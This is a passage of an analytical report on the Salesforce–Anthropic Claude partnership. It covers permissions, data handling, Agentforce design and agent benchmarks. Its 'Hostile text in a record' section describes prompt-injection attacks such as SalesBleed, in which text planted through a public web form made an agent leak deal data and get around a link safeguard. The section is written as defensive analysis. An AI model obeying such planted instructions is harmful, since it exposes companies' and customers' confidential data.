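If the administrator hides deal values from the integration user, Claude can't use that account to give the figure to Tom or Priya. Anthropic suggests that administrators can set a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. That protects the data, but it could make Claude much less useful to account managers in channels whose members have different permissions.

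According to Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools*, the first credential an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors page works by default in every workspace and channel as soon as the administrator saves it. The connector has no setting for which records Claude can see, so the administrator has to restrict the integration user inside Salesforce. Anthropic recommends starting with read-only access. An administrator can also limit the credential to certain channels, which seems a better starting point for CRM data than the default.

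#### When Claude Tag borrows a person's access

In a one-to-one message, Claude Tag normally works through the person's own Claude account and connections instead of its own account. It can also do this in a channel if the person agrees, but only for that person's requests. Priya could therefore let Claude use her Salesforce connection to answer her question, but Claude couldn't use that connection to answer Tom's.

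But Claude posts the answer in the channel, where Tom can read it. Priya can choose to review every result before it is posted, or let Claude hold back only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. The check looks for customer and deal information, among other things. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes the check as "a screen, not a guarantee". It also ignores differences in permissions, so it wouldn't consider that Salesforce hides the figure from Tom.

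On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require human review of every such result, while on the cheaper Team plan each member decides. Neither plan has an organisation-wide off switch for the feature, so a company that wants to keep personal Salesforce connections out of channels has to restrict the connector itself.

Anthropic has said it plans to add a check so that Claude acts only when both the channel's settings and the permissions of the person asking allow it. With this check, Tom would get no figure from Claude Tag. In early December, Anthropic's *Agent identity* still described access as the same for everyone in the channel.

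### Where the data goes

Inside Salesforce's own products, customers get Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic said in 2025 that all of Claude's traffic stays within Salesforce's virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of a cloud provider's network. This is the main part of the Trust Boundary, and it means the records an Agentforce agent reads don't have to go to Anthropic's own service. Apex Hours considered this the sentence in the announcement that matters most to banks and hospitals.

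Salesforce made that promise about Claude inside Salesforce, and it should not be applied to Salesforce in Claude. The plugin brings records from Salesforce into Anthropic's application, which the customer uses under a separate contract. Claude Tag also runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. A company that approved Claude in Agentforce because the data stayed inside the boundary should review the plugin separately.

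Salesforce's permissions also stop controlling information once Claude has copied it somewhere else. Suppose Priya saves a dashboard of her accounts as a file and then moves to another team. Salesforce will block her new requests for those accounts, but the file will still contain the old figures.

The launch material barely covers how long anyone keeps the data. On the Claudeforce product page, Salesforce promises "zero data retention on Sonnet, Opus and Haiku", three of Anthropic's models. Salesforce doesn't define the term there, but it usually means that the model's provider doesn't store the user's requests or the model's answers after processing them.

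Anthropic's website also lists two other Claude models, Fable and Mythos, which are not named in the promise. A buyer therefore can't rely on the promise for those models, though the omission doesn't show that Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use them. Until a contract covers them, a cautious company could restrict its sellers to the three named models.

It is also unclear how the promise applies to saved conversations. If a seller can reopen last week's pipeline review in Claude, someone has stored a copy. The buyer should find out who holds that copy, how long they keep it, and whether deleting a contact in Salesforce affects it. These questions also matter to the people whose names, phone numbers and emails are in the CRM.

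### Too much access

Many companies have given employees more Salesforce access than they need. People change roles and keep their old permissions, or an administrator solves an urgent problem by granting a broad permission and never removes it. The State of AI, a commentary site, called this "permission debt" and argued that the plugin can be only as secure as the permissions it inherits.

Having to open records one at a time used to limit the damage from accidental access. Suppose a seller is mistakenly given access to 20,000 accounts. Opening one every 30 seconds would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, so the seller would probably never discover most of them. Claude could search them all to answer one vague question. Apex Hours also warned that the plugin's first-run dashboard starts by reading across everything the connection can reach.

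Salesforce users with the right permissions could already run reports and export them, so the slow screens did little to stop anyone who wanted to take data. But an honest salesperson can now come across confidential information without looking for it.

To solve this problem, the company has to remove the excess permissions or give Claude narrower access to the data. Read-only tools and approval for changes don't solve it, because the harm comes from reading. Salesforce lets administrators narrow access by defining fixed queries for an agent, so that Claude could retrieve, for example, only the open deals in a seller's own territory. Users then lose some of the freedom to ask anything, which is much of the plugin's appeal.

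Administrators and developers need to take particular care because they often have permission to change user accounts, code and settings across the whole system, and Claude gets the same permissions when it works for them. An administrator who wants help with a sales report would do better to connect through an account with an ordinary seller's permissions.

### Wrong changes that Salesforce permits

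Salesforce won't stop Claude from marking the wrong deal as lost if the seller using Claude has permission to edit that deal.

The usual safeguard is to have the seller approve changes first, and Anthropic described the plugin this way at its beta release. This works if the seller reads the request, but many people will probably stop checking after approving forty correct updates in a row. Neither company has published figures on how often sellers catch a mistake.

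MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive to indicate when an application should ask for confirmation. Salesforce's *General Best Practices* calls these labels "hints, not enforcement", because some applications ignore them. The labels are even less informative on the Headless 360 server, which sends every kind of change through one tool. If an administrator sets that tool to "Always allow" so that sellers needn't approve every logged phone call, deletions no longer need approval either.

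Salesforce's own permissions provide a firmer limit. If sellers don't have permission to delete accounts, Claude can't delete accounts for them, whatever its settings. Few sellers need to delete accounts, so withholding that permission causes little disruption. The same approach won't work for ordinary edits, because sellers need to make them.

Salesforce also offers a hosted server that can only read records, so Claude can't make wrong changes through it. Sellers then have to enter updates by hand, which is one of the tasks the plugin is meant to do for them. This is still a reasonable way for many companies to begin, because they can compare Claude's suggestions with what sellers enter before letting it change any records.

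Salesforce recommends trying larger changes first in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system for testing. This suits an administrator who asks Claude to build an integration or alter a workflow, because they can inspect the change and then repeat it in the live system. It is less useful for a seller's daily updates, which are only worth making in the live records. Even after a successful test, Claude may choose different steps the next time.

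### Hostile text in a record

Much of the text in a CRM comes from outsiders, such as emails from customers and forms that strangers fill in on the company's website. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions for an AI model into this kind of text, hoping the model will follow them when it reads the record for another purpose.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, showed in 2026 that this could happen in Agentforce. Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an outsider could submit hostile text through a public form and wait for an agent to process the resulting record. The outsider could then make the agent send out confidential data, including company names and deal sizes. The attack required no Salesforce login, and no employee had to click on anything.

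Zenity reported the problem, which it named SalesBleed, to Salesforce in June. Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August, eight days before it announced Claudeforce, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. In September 2025, another security company, Noma, had disclosed a similar Agentforce flaw called ForcedLeak, which Salesforce also fixed. Two such findings in about a year suggest that fixing each flaw separately won't remove the underlying weakness.

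The agent has permission to read the data, so permission checks don't stop the attack. The permission alone doesn't show whether a request serves the user or the stranger who wrote the record.

SalesBleed concerned Agentforce, and Zenity didn't show that the same attack works on Salesforce in Claude. But its researchers warned that any agent is at risk if it reads text from outsiders, can display links or images, and has access to sensitive data. The plugin clearly reads outsiders' text and has access to sensitive data, and Claude can produce interactive pages, so companies should test the plugin for this weakness.

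In its guidance on personal connectors in Slack, Anthropic says Claude is designed to treat what it reads as information to weigh, not as commands. That should stop many attacks, but Claude may not always behave as designed. Requiring approval can help when hostile text asks for a change to a record, because the seller may notice a change nobody requested. It does much less to prevent theft if the seller has already allowed Claude to read freely. Read-only tools leave the same gap, since data can be stolen without being changed.

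Controlling where data can go is more promising. For Claude Tag, Anthropic blocks network requests from Claude's working environment except to sites the company has allowed and a standard list of software sites that is open by default. But the control has to work without exceptions. Salesforce also had a safeguard against leaks through outgoing links, and SalesBleed got around it.

Limiting an agent's access also reduces the damage when every other safeguard fails. An agent that can't read the size of a deal can't reveal it, however the attack is worded. Companies can plant harmless test instructions in a sandbox to see whether an agent follows them, although passing those tests is only weak evidence that it will resist wording nobody tried.

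### Thefts through connected applications

Zenity's work was a demonstration by researchers, and Poireault reported no theft by criminals using it. The known large thefts of Salesforce data in this period involved other companies' software that customers had connected to their CRM. Such software holds an access token, a digital pass that lets it keep working without asking for the password again. (These tokens have nothing to do with the units of text in which AI companies measure use.)

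In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, to take data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies. Later that year, Salesforce revoked the tokens of applications from Gainsight, a customer-success software company, while it investigated unauthorised access to customer data. Silverman's *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* describes the Gainsight case alongside a separate November 2026 attack on website scripts, and readers could easily mistake the two for one new theft of CRM data.

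A similar breach happened in 2026. Klue, a market intelligence company, found unauthorised activity in its systems on 12 June. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reported that the attacker had reached data in customers' Salesforce systems and other sales platforms. The affected customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

These incidents are relevant because Claude is also an outside application with access to the CRM, though none of them involved Salesforce in Claude or required an AI model to make a mistake. By default, a login through Salesforce's hosted MCP servers can last for a year. Salesforce advises administrators to shorten that period. They can also limit connections to known network addresses and cancel tokens in bulk if they suspect a theft.

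A stolen credential would expose different amounts of data in the two Claudeforce designs. A token stolen from one seller's plugin exposes what that seller can see, although a break-in where many sellers' tokens are stored would be far worse. Claude Tag's single credential gives access to everything the integration user can reach. Anthropic stores that credential separately and adds it to requests as they leave Claude's working environment, so the model never has it and hostile text can't make the model reveal it. That doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the credential store, which is another good reason to give the integration user as little access as possible.

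## Claude inside Salesforce's own products and Slack

In the other half of the deal, Claude runs inside products that Salesforce sells. It is the default in some of them, while in others the customer has to select it from a list. A shopper using a customer service chat may be talking to Claude without having heard of Anthropic.

### How an Agentforce agent plans, acts and checks

Companies use Agentforce to build agents for customer service, sales, marketing and online shops. Those agents run on software called the Atlas Reasoning Engine. Atlas uses a language model when an agent has to interpret something or choose what to do next, and conventional software for the rest. Salesforce's *Discover the Atlas Reasoning Engine* describes Atlas as the "brain" of Agentforce, which is a little misleading because Atlas is not itself a language model.

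In *Inside the Brain of Agentforce*, Nyberg and Mui divide an agent into state, flow and side effects. State is the agent's memory of the conversation and of earlier dealings with the customer. Flow is the logic that determines the next step. Side effects are the changes it makes outside the conversation, such as updating a record or escalating a case to a person.

Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an Agentforce agent, and a customer writes, "The dinner set arrived in pieces and I need it for Saturday." A router passes the message to the returns subagent, a specialised part of the agent with its own instructions and tools. The model processes the message and requests the customer's recent orders. Atlas runs the lookup and adds the result to the state. The model then uses the state to select another action, perhaps checking whether a replacement could arrive in time. This continues until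 the model produces an answer, a question for the customer or a handoff to a person.

An earlier product, Agentforce Assistant, wrote a complete plan first, then carried out the steps one by one. Gupta explains in *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce* that it could not ask the user for a correction if the plan was wrong. For example, a plan to send a new dinner set would have been useless once a lookup showed that the shop had none left.

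In Atlas, the model does some of the checking itself. Nyberg and Mui describe agents that reason with "self-reflection", and Salesforce also prompts the model to give reasons for the actions it selects. Whoever builds the agent can read those reasons in Agent Builder. Salesforce claims this greatly reduces hallucinations (statements the model has made up). But a model can give a convincing reason for a bad choice, so the reasons are probably more useful for debugging an agent than for protecting its customers. Guardrails, the limits a company sets on an agent's actions, are a stronger check if ordinary software enforces them.

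Nyberg and Mui reported that, in early customer service pilots, Atlas doubled the relevance of responses and raised accuracy by 33% compared with rival and home-made systems. They didn't describe the tests or name the language model behind the agents, so the figures don't measure what Claude adds.

### Which model does the reasoning

Salesforce called Claude only "a reasoning model" for Atlas, but The Next Web called it "the reasoning model". Ellison (2026), on the news site Forkast, described Claude as the default across all of Salesforce and concluded that the industry was moving from flexibility towards lock-in.

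Salesforce's own documentation contradicts both accounts. According to *Supported Models* as it stood in late September 2026, administrators choose a default model option for all their company's agents. The "Salesforce Default" option is a mix of models that Salesforce manages, "currently including GPT-4o", an OpenAI model. To make Claude the company-wide default, an administrator picks the "AWS-Hosted" option. A company that kept Salesforce Default may not have been using Claude at all, although Salesforce doesn't list every model in the mix.

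Parts of that page are out of date. Salesforce still names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the AWS-Hosted option, but further down says it reroutes requests for Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6. The mention of GPT-4o could also be out of date. The list of available models looks more current and includes eight Claude models, as well as models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Google's Gemini had been part of Atlas since the previous autumn, according to InsiderPH's *Salesforce deepens ties with OpenAI, Google to power enterprises* (2025).

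A company can use different models within one agent. A subagent's model setting overrides the agent's, which overrides the company-wide default, according to Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script*. In Salesforce's example, a reservations subagent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro while the agent's other subagents use Claude Haiku 4.5.

The router often uses Salesforce's own model for sorting requests, EinsteinHyperClassifier, instead. Salesforce describes it as more accurate and much faster than other language models at this job. It can pass a conversation to the right subagent but can't use any other tools. The kitchenware customer might therefore deal with models from Salesforce, Anthropic and Google in a single chat.

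Of the models on Salesforce's list, only Anthropic's and Amazon's run entirely inside the Trust Boundary, which is one reason to choose Claude. But Claude may be able to read much less at once in Agentforce than in Anthropic's own application. If a company turns on data masking, which hides sensitive details from the model, Salesforce limits every model to 65,536 tokens per request, including the answer, or about a fifteenth of a million-token context window.

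### Seven places where Claude is used

| Product | What Claude does there | Claude's position |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Reasoning Engine | Interprets requests and chooses an agent's next action | One choice among several |
| Agent Builder | Supplies the reasoning for agents that customers design | One choice among several |
| Agentforce Vibes | Writes and changes code for Salesforce systems | Default, but users can switch |
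| Agentforce Coworker | Helps employees from within the Salesforce screens | Default |
| Slackbot | Acts as each person's assistant in Slack | Default |
| Claude Tag | Works on shared tasks in Slack channels | The only model family |
| Slack Code | Writes code in channels that a team can watch | One coding agent among several |

Customers design an agent in Agent Builder, and Atlas runs it. Apex Hours pointed out that Claude had been available in Agentforce since late 2025, so nothing changed in August for a company that had already selected it.

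In **Agentforce Vibes**, a lead agent can divide a coding job among subagents that each handle one kind of work, such as writing Apex code or testing it. Each subagent works on a separate copy of the files so that they don't overwrite one another's work. In Plan Mode, Vibes plans the changes but doesn't edit any files until the user approves. Salesforce says the tool runs on "Claude and Mastra agent orchestration engines", which coordinate an agent's steps, so Vibes uses more of Anthropic's technology than just the language model.

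Users can change the default model in Vibes by clicking its name and picking another, even in the middle of a conversation, and the tool keeps the context. The available models depend on which AI provider the employer has set up, according to Salesforce's *Model Selection*.

In the August release, Salesforce didn't say whether customers can replace Claude in **Agentforce Coworker** or **Slackbot**. Apex Hours told administrators that "default" doesn't mean "only", but its examples were Agent Builder and Prompt Builder, a tool for writing reusable prompts. A buyer who wants a different model in Coworker or Slackbot would need to check with Salesforce before buying.

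Slackbot finds information, prepares people for meetings and carries out tasks. Salesforce released the current version to customers on 13 January 2026, after using it internally. The company presented it as an agent and "not just an assistant", because it can act on what it finds.

An example on Anthropic's site shows **Claude Tag** investigating slow software. It checks response times in the monitoring service Datadog, compares a recent release with the main code, reproduces the slow database query and begins to submit a fix. Claude Tag requires a Claude Team or Enterprise plan, but the people in a channel don't each need a Claude seat.

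Every Claude Tag reply comes from a Claude model, so "default" can only mean the Claude model that replies unless a user asks for another. Users can ask in ordinary words, and the model's name appears at the foot of each reply.

Apex Hours listed Slack Code among the Slack products where Claude is the default, but Salesforce called Anthropic only a founding partner, and other companies' agents also work there. Salesforce (2025) had announced the previous October that Slack users could assign coding work to OpenAI's Codex by tagging it in a channel. Claude therefore seems to be "the default model for Slack" in the features that Slack itself provides, while other companies' agents can use their own models.

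### Benioff's argument for combining the two kinds of system

Benioff made a general case for the partnership in the August release: "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason." A language model is probabilistic because it chooses among likely next words, so its output varies, while a deterministic system always gives the same result for the same input. Benioff thinks a company needs a model to handle situations nobody planned for and fixed software to apply its rules every time.

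The broken dinner set shows how this could work. The set cost $620 and arrived nine days ago. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a manager has to approve any refund above $500. The model works out that "in pieces" means damage, identifies the order, and finds that no replacement can arrive by Saturday. It offers a refund, the customer accepts, and the model submits a request for $620 with "damaged" as the reason.

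A fixed workflow then compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit and the amount with the $500 limit, and sends the request to a manager. Even if the customer persuades the model that the case is too urgent to wait, the workflow won't release the money without approval.

Swapping the two roles would work badly. A rule that searched for the word "broken" would miss this message. A model that applied the $500 limit correctly in 99.5% of cases would still get about 50 wrong in every 10,000, whereas software that compares two numbers gets none wrong if the numbers are right.

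The division is harder to draw when a rule depends on the model's judgment. Suppose the shop pays for the return of damaged goods but charges customers who change their minds. Another customer writes that the glaze on a bowl is uneven and "not what I expected". This could be a defect or a change of mind. The model has to pick one, and the workflow will then correctly apply the matching rule, even if the model picked wrongly.

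The model might also find a way around a limit without breaking it. Two refunds of $310 for the same dinner set would both pass, unless the workflow adds up all the refunds on an order. A fixed rule would also refuse a claim on day 31 from a customer of ten years, which a good manager might accept. If the shop lets the model make exceptions, the 30-day limit is no longer fixed.

A sensible approach is for the workflow to check facts that the model didn't supply, such as the price and the delivery date, and for people to review a sample of the model's judgements. For the shop, that would mean regularly reading some of the messages behind refunds for "damaged" goods.

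Benioff is right that the two kinds of system complement each other, but "deterministic systems don't reason" is too strong. Gupta's own explanation of reasoning engines includes drawing conclusions from fixed rules. Fixed rules are poor at interpreting messages that the people who wrote them didn't anticipate.

The argument also doesn't show that a company needs these two suppliers. The shop could enforce its refund limits in any database with a workflow system and use another capable model to read the messages. Salesforce offered a similar combination with Google's Gemini in 2025, called "hybrid reasoning". And in Vibes, Claude helps write the fixed code that is supposed to constrain models like it, so its mistakes can end up in the rules.

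### How each company uses the other's products

Anthropic already relies on Salesforce and Slack, and Salesforce expects Anthropic to adopt more products for connecting data and automating work. Salesforce's engineers use Claude Code, and the company also listed Claude as its internal default for Slackbot, Coworker and Headless 360.

In August 2026, Salesforce promised its staff Claude tools, which it described as "preferred". On 2 December, it announced plans to also give its developers and knowledge workers wider access to ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI and Salesforce Expand Partnership With ChatGPT Workflows* (2026). Salesforce evidently doesn't take "preferred" to mean that its staff will use only Claude.

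Anthropic isn't a unique customer for Salesforce either. OpenAI uses Salesforce and Slack across its business, according to Salesforce (2026).

Using each other's products gives both companies a demanding customer who can report problems early. Their use of each other's products is weaker evidence of quality than a purchase by an unrelated company, because Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic and both want the partnership to look successful. Once Salesforce's employees have both Claude and ChatGPT, data on which one they choose would be more informative than either announcement.

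### Whether the defaults had changed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, Salesforce does not appear to have replaced Claude as the default in Vibes, Coworker or Slackbot, but it has been adding other models alongside Claude. Slack Voice, due in early 2027, will use OpenAI's voice technology, according to *Salesforce and OpenAI Launch ChatGPTforce, Bringing the CRM Into ChatGPT* (Faisal, 2026).

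Koa, the CRM model that Salesforce launched in September, could matter more to Claude's place in Agentforce. Nordqvist (2026) noted in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron* that Salesforce trained Koa on synthetic business scenarios and now has a reasoning model for Agentforce that it hosts and controls. Salesforce could move routine work to Koa and still offer Claude for harder tasks.

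The behavior of a company's agents can also change while Claude remains the selected model. When a provider shuts down an old version, Salesforce redirects requests for it to a replacement, as it did with Sonnet 4. The replacement may follow the same instructions differently, so Salesforce recommends testing each part of an application with it as soon as Salesforce announces a model's retirement.

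## Evidence on how well AI agents do sales work

In simulated tests from 2026, the best AI agents complete roughly four out of five CRM tasks, though they sometimes fail when they repeat a task they had completed. Salesforce claims large time savings among its own staff but hasn't explained how it measured them. The evidence from customers is mixed and mostly about Agentforce.

### Hours, users and clicks

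In the August press release, Salesforce credited Slackbot with 8.1 million hours of "annualized productivity gains" among its own employees. People Matters, a human resources news site, reported that the previous quarter's figure was 3.8 million hours and that Salesforce had more than 80,000 employees. Apex Hours reported that 83% of the workforce uses Slackbot.

On those numbers, about 66,400 people use Slackbot and each saves 122 hours a year, or about 2 hours 20 minutes a week. This is believable for an assistant people use all day. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* reports that users average 68 sessions a week with Slack's agents. If Salesforce's own staff use them that much, each session saves about two minutes.

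Salesforce annualized its figure of 8.1 million hours saved, meaning it scaled up a shorter period to a full year, so its staff had not yet saved that many hours. The company didn't say whether it timed people, surveyed them, or multiplied the number of requests by an assumed saving. If it used an assumed saving, the total would double whenever usage doubled, even if the answers were poor. It's also unclear whether Salesforce subtracted the time people spent checking Slackbot's work.

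Apex Hours gave more weight to the 83% adoption figure, because adoption is harder to fake and outsiders can't audit the hours. But the adoption figure is also less informative, because Salesforce owns Slack, its employees work in Slack, and someone who asked Slackbot a single question may count as a user. Both figures cover the whole workforce, including engineers, so neither is much evidence about selling.

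Stokes's "10,000 clicks" can't be literally true for most sellers. At ten clicks per deal, a seller would need 1,000 open deals to reach that. A seller with 40 deals would make about 400 clicks and probably spend most of the time reading. The 30 seconds covers only Claude's part. The seller still has to read the plan and check some of it against the records. Stokes gave no time for the whole job, but cutting it from half an hour to five minutes, for example, would still be very useful.

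### CRMArena-Pro, the 2025 test

Salesforce's research group published an early benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) for this kind of work, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). It tested agents in two Salesforce systems filled with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. The 19 kinds of task included routing a support case, drawing lessons from sales calls and finding invalid products on a quote. Agents could search the records but not change them.

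The researchers ran each task two ways. In the single-turn version, the agent received the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model played the user and revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the nine models. When it had to hold a conversation, its success rate fell from 54.1% to 35.1% at the company selling to businesses and from 58.3% to 30.0% at the other company. The researchers examined 20 of its failures and found that in nine of them it hadn't collected all the information it needed.

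Gemini scored much higher on following a set workflow (83% and 90% in the single-turn version) than on tasks that depended on reading text such as emails and call transcripts (about 35%). This weakness matters for the plugin because preparing for a sales call is mostly reading.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents would refuse requests for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number or unpublished pricing rules. In the business-to-business results, no model refused more than 3% of these requests under standard instructions. Explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to protect confidential data raised its refusal rate from 0.4% to 24.2% in the single-turn version, but its score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. This is a bigger concern for Agentforce agents that talk to customers than for the plugin, whose users are employees with their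 own Salesforce permissions.

The nine models are now out of date, and none of them was a Claude model.

### What changed in 2026

On 2 December 2026, Salesforce researchers released a harder kind of test, in which agents change records as well as look them up. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 555 tasks, all with a simulated user. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, which may cover the actions it takes, the final state of the records, what it tells the user and what it must leave alone.

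In one run, an agent processed the same $15.50 purchase twice. It still passed the checks on its reply to the customer, its actions, and their order. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

| Model | All 555 tasks | Customer support (125 tasks) | Sales (18 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 17 passed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 16 passed |
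| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 62.4% | 15 passed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 16 passed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 61.6% | 18 passed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 56.0% | 12 passed |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 15 passed |

The test had only 18 sales tasks, far too few to rank the models, though the sales results look encouraging. GPT-4.1 Nano, which tied for last place overall, passed as many sales tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test also left out Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, so the results may understate what Claude can do.

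Much of the difference between the 35% and 84% scores, recorded a year and a half apart, must come from the tests themselves rather than from better agents. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from April 2025, scored 64% on the test that produced the 84% score.

Comparing old and new models on the same tasks shows progress more clearly. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 97 CRM tasks, where GPT-4.1 scored 82%, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 91%, and Salesforce's own model, Koa, scored 87%. The sales development agent had about 19 tasks, judging by the percentages. GPT-5.5 passed all of them. Koa passed 84%, the same as the Nvidia model it was built from, so Salesforce's extra training brought no visible gain on those tasks.

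Scores also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 passed 81% of the tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench, but one configuration passed only 28% in *EmailBench* (2026), which covers office email and related work. The best result in *EmailBench* was 33.5%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its scores may be low partly because 54 of the 206 scenarios failed a later check of whether the agent had the access it needed.

Companies can also design tests that suit their own products. *Sales Research Agent and Sales Research Bench* (Bhol, 2025) reported that Microsoft's agent for analysing sales data beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Microsoft, where Bhol works, created both the agent and the test. Banerjee and colleagues work at Salesforce, but their results deserve more trust because they ranked no Salesforce models and published their benchmark's code.

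### Success once and success every time

A sales team needs an agent that can do the same job correctly every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency on 507 business tasks from areas such as retail, insurance and internal IT support, but not sales. The agents attempted each task 20 times, using tools compatible with MCP, the standard that the Salesforce plugin relies on.

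Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-try success rate, 66.5%, but it succeeded in all 20 tries on only 47.5% of the tasks. The corresponding rates for Kimi-K3 were 57.4% and 17.6%.

Opus 5's result is better than it first appears, because it handles nearly half of the tasks very dependably. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. A company could therefore start with those of its own tasks that Opus 5 handles dependably, but it would have to try each task more than once to identify them.

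### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each of *n* steps right independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting them all right is *pⁿ*. Tasks in Li and colleagues' test averaged 4.4 to 8.8 actions, depending on the business area.

| Success per step | 4 steps | 9 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 91% | 82% |
| 95% | 81% | 63% | 36% |
| 90% | 66% | 39% | 12% |

The 507 tasks averaged about six actions each. Opus 5's overall success rate of 66.5% therefore corresponds to about 93.5% per action, so an agent that usually gets each step right can still fail a third of its tasks. This is a rough guide, because some steps are harder than others and agents can recover from mistakes, as Claude did in Ozil's resort demonstration.

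Approval by the seller can keep many of Claude's mistakes out of the CRM, though it doesn't make Claude more accurate. If a task has six steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the last one saves a change to Salesforce, Claude would get everything right 73.5% of the time. Without approval, the other 26.5% of tasks would end with a wrong record if every failure produced a wrong change that Salesforce's rules allowed.

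If the seller reviews each change and catches four out of five wrong ones, 5.3% of tasks end with a wrong record and the seller rejects the change in another 21.2%. If Claude retries the rejected tasks once with the same odds, 89.1% of all tasks end correctly, 6.4% leave a wrong record, and 4.5% go back to the seller to do by hand.

These results depend heavily on the seller's attention. If a tired seller caught only one wrong change in five, 21.2% of tasks would end with a wrong record on the first try, which is hardly better than having no approval at all.

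On the tasks where Banerjee and colleagues graded the reply, Claude Opus 5 gave 363 satisfactory replies, but in 38 of those cases, about one in ten, it had failed another requirement. A seller who approves changes based on Claude's summary could miss such failures.

For all 16 systems, the most common kind of failure was not completing an action the task required. Even careful review of the actions Claude proposes won't catch one it leaves out. If Claude doesn't log a call, the seller gets no approval request and may not notice until the next pipeline review.

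### What customers and partners report

Salesforce's August release gave no results from the pilot of Salesforce in Claude. When Anthropic introduced the beta in September, it wrote that sellers often spend hours a day on meeting preparation and follow-up, time the plugin is supposed to save. Most of the customer evidence so far concerns Agentforce, which has been on sale since 2024.

The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed Salesforce partners, the outside firms that install Salesforce's software. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, published the day before the Claudeforce announcement, attributed the finding in its title to customers instead of these partners. It cited the survey through another news site, The Register.

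In *Salesforce Partners Are Not Seeing Agentforce ROI*, Semjonova reported that 11% of the partners surveyed had seen little immediate interest in Agentforce and 56% expected interest to come later. The remaining third were starting to see purchases and trials. None of them said that Agentforce had driven recent bookings.

Neither article gives the number of partners surveyed. The sample may have been small, since the percentages exactly match one, five and three firms out of nine, though larger samples could give the same figures.

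The survey is good evidence that Agentforce had not yet brought these firms much work. It is weaker evidence about customers, because partners may not see projects that customers do themselves or with Salesforce's own engineers. It also doesn't measure Salesforce's revenue from Agentforce, which the company says is growing quickly.

KeyBanc, another investment bank, had earlier surveyed buyers of the software. Morgan reports in *Why Salesforce Customers ‘Still Aren't Sold on Agentforce’* that many chief information officers were unconvinced by the product and unwilling to pay their CRM supplier for AI. MarTech's *Salesforce’s woes underline marketing’s agentic AI problems* quotes KeyBanc's conclusion that "Agentforce, as a product, just isn't there." KeyBanc also found that customers' data was in too poor a state for useful AI work.

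Benioff called the KeyBanc report a "bad call". A Salesforce spokesperson, also responding to KeyBanc rather than TD Cowen, told The Register that Agentforce was the fastest-growing product in the company's history and that customers such as Engine, Falabella and AAA had gone live in weeks. KeyBanc's complaint could still be right, since a company can buy and install the product quickly and still get little from it.

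Other reports are more favourable. Valoir's *Accelerating Agentic Time to Value*, which Salesforce hosts on its website, quotes one customer whose agent answered hard questions with 71% accuracy and another whose call volume fell by 63%. Both comments are about customer service, not sales. Salesforce also surveyed 2,025 people who make decisions about AI agents, and published the results the day after the Claudeforce announcement. Among the 30% who already had agents in production, deployments took an average of about eight months to pay for themselves. This figure is self-reported and leaves out companies that gave up before reaching production.

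The closest thing to a sales result is in Salesforce's index, which reports that retailers using AI agents during the holiday season had four times the sales growth rate of other retailers. But retailers that adopt agents early may also have better websites and larger marketing budgets, so the agents may account for little of the difference.

Forrester's *Salesforce Dreams Of The Agentic Enterprise*, written after an earlier Dreamforce, reported "little adoption or impact from AI agents", based on conversations with customers. At the time, Salesforce claimed 6,000 paying customers for Agentforce. This suggests that the customer count is a poor guide to how much customers use the product.

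Salesforce's survey found that clean, well-managed data and a clearly defined job for the agent predicted success better than starting early did, and KeyBanc's survey agrees. The finding probably applies to the Claude plugin too, since it reads the same CRM records.

### A fair test of the plugin

None of the tests described here used Salesforce in Claude, its 37 skills or real sellers. A company could test the plugin fairly by randomly assigning some sellers to use it while others continue with Salesforce's ordinary screens. A third group could use Claude with the basic Salesforce connector, which would show whether the skills add anything.

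The company should time whole jobs, including the minutes sellers spend checking Claude's work. It should also have a reviewer compare a sample of record changes with the original emails and calls, without telling the reviewer which group made each change. The reviewer should count missing updates as well as wrong ones, and record how many of Claude's wrong changes the sellers approved. The sellers should include people with messy records and no special interest in AI.

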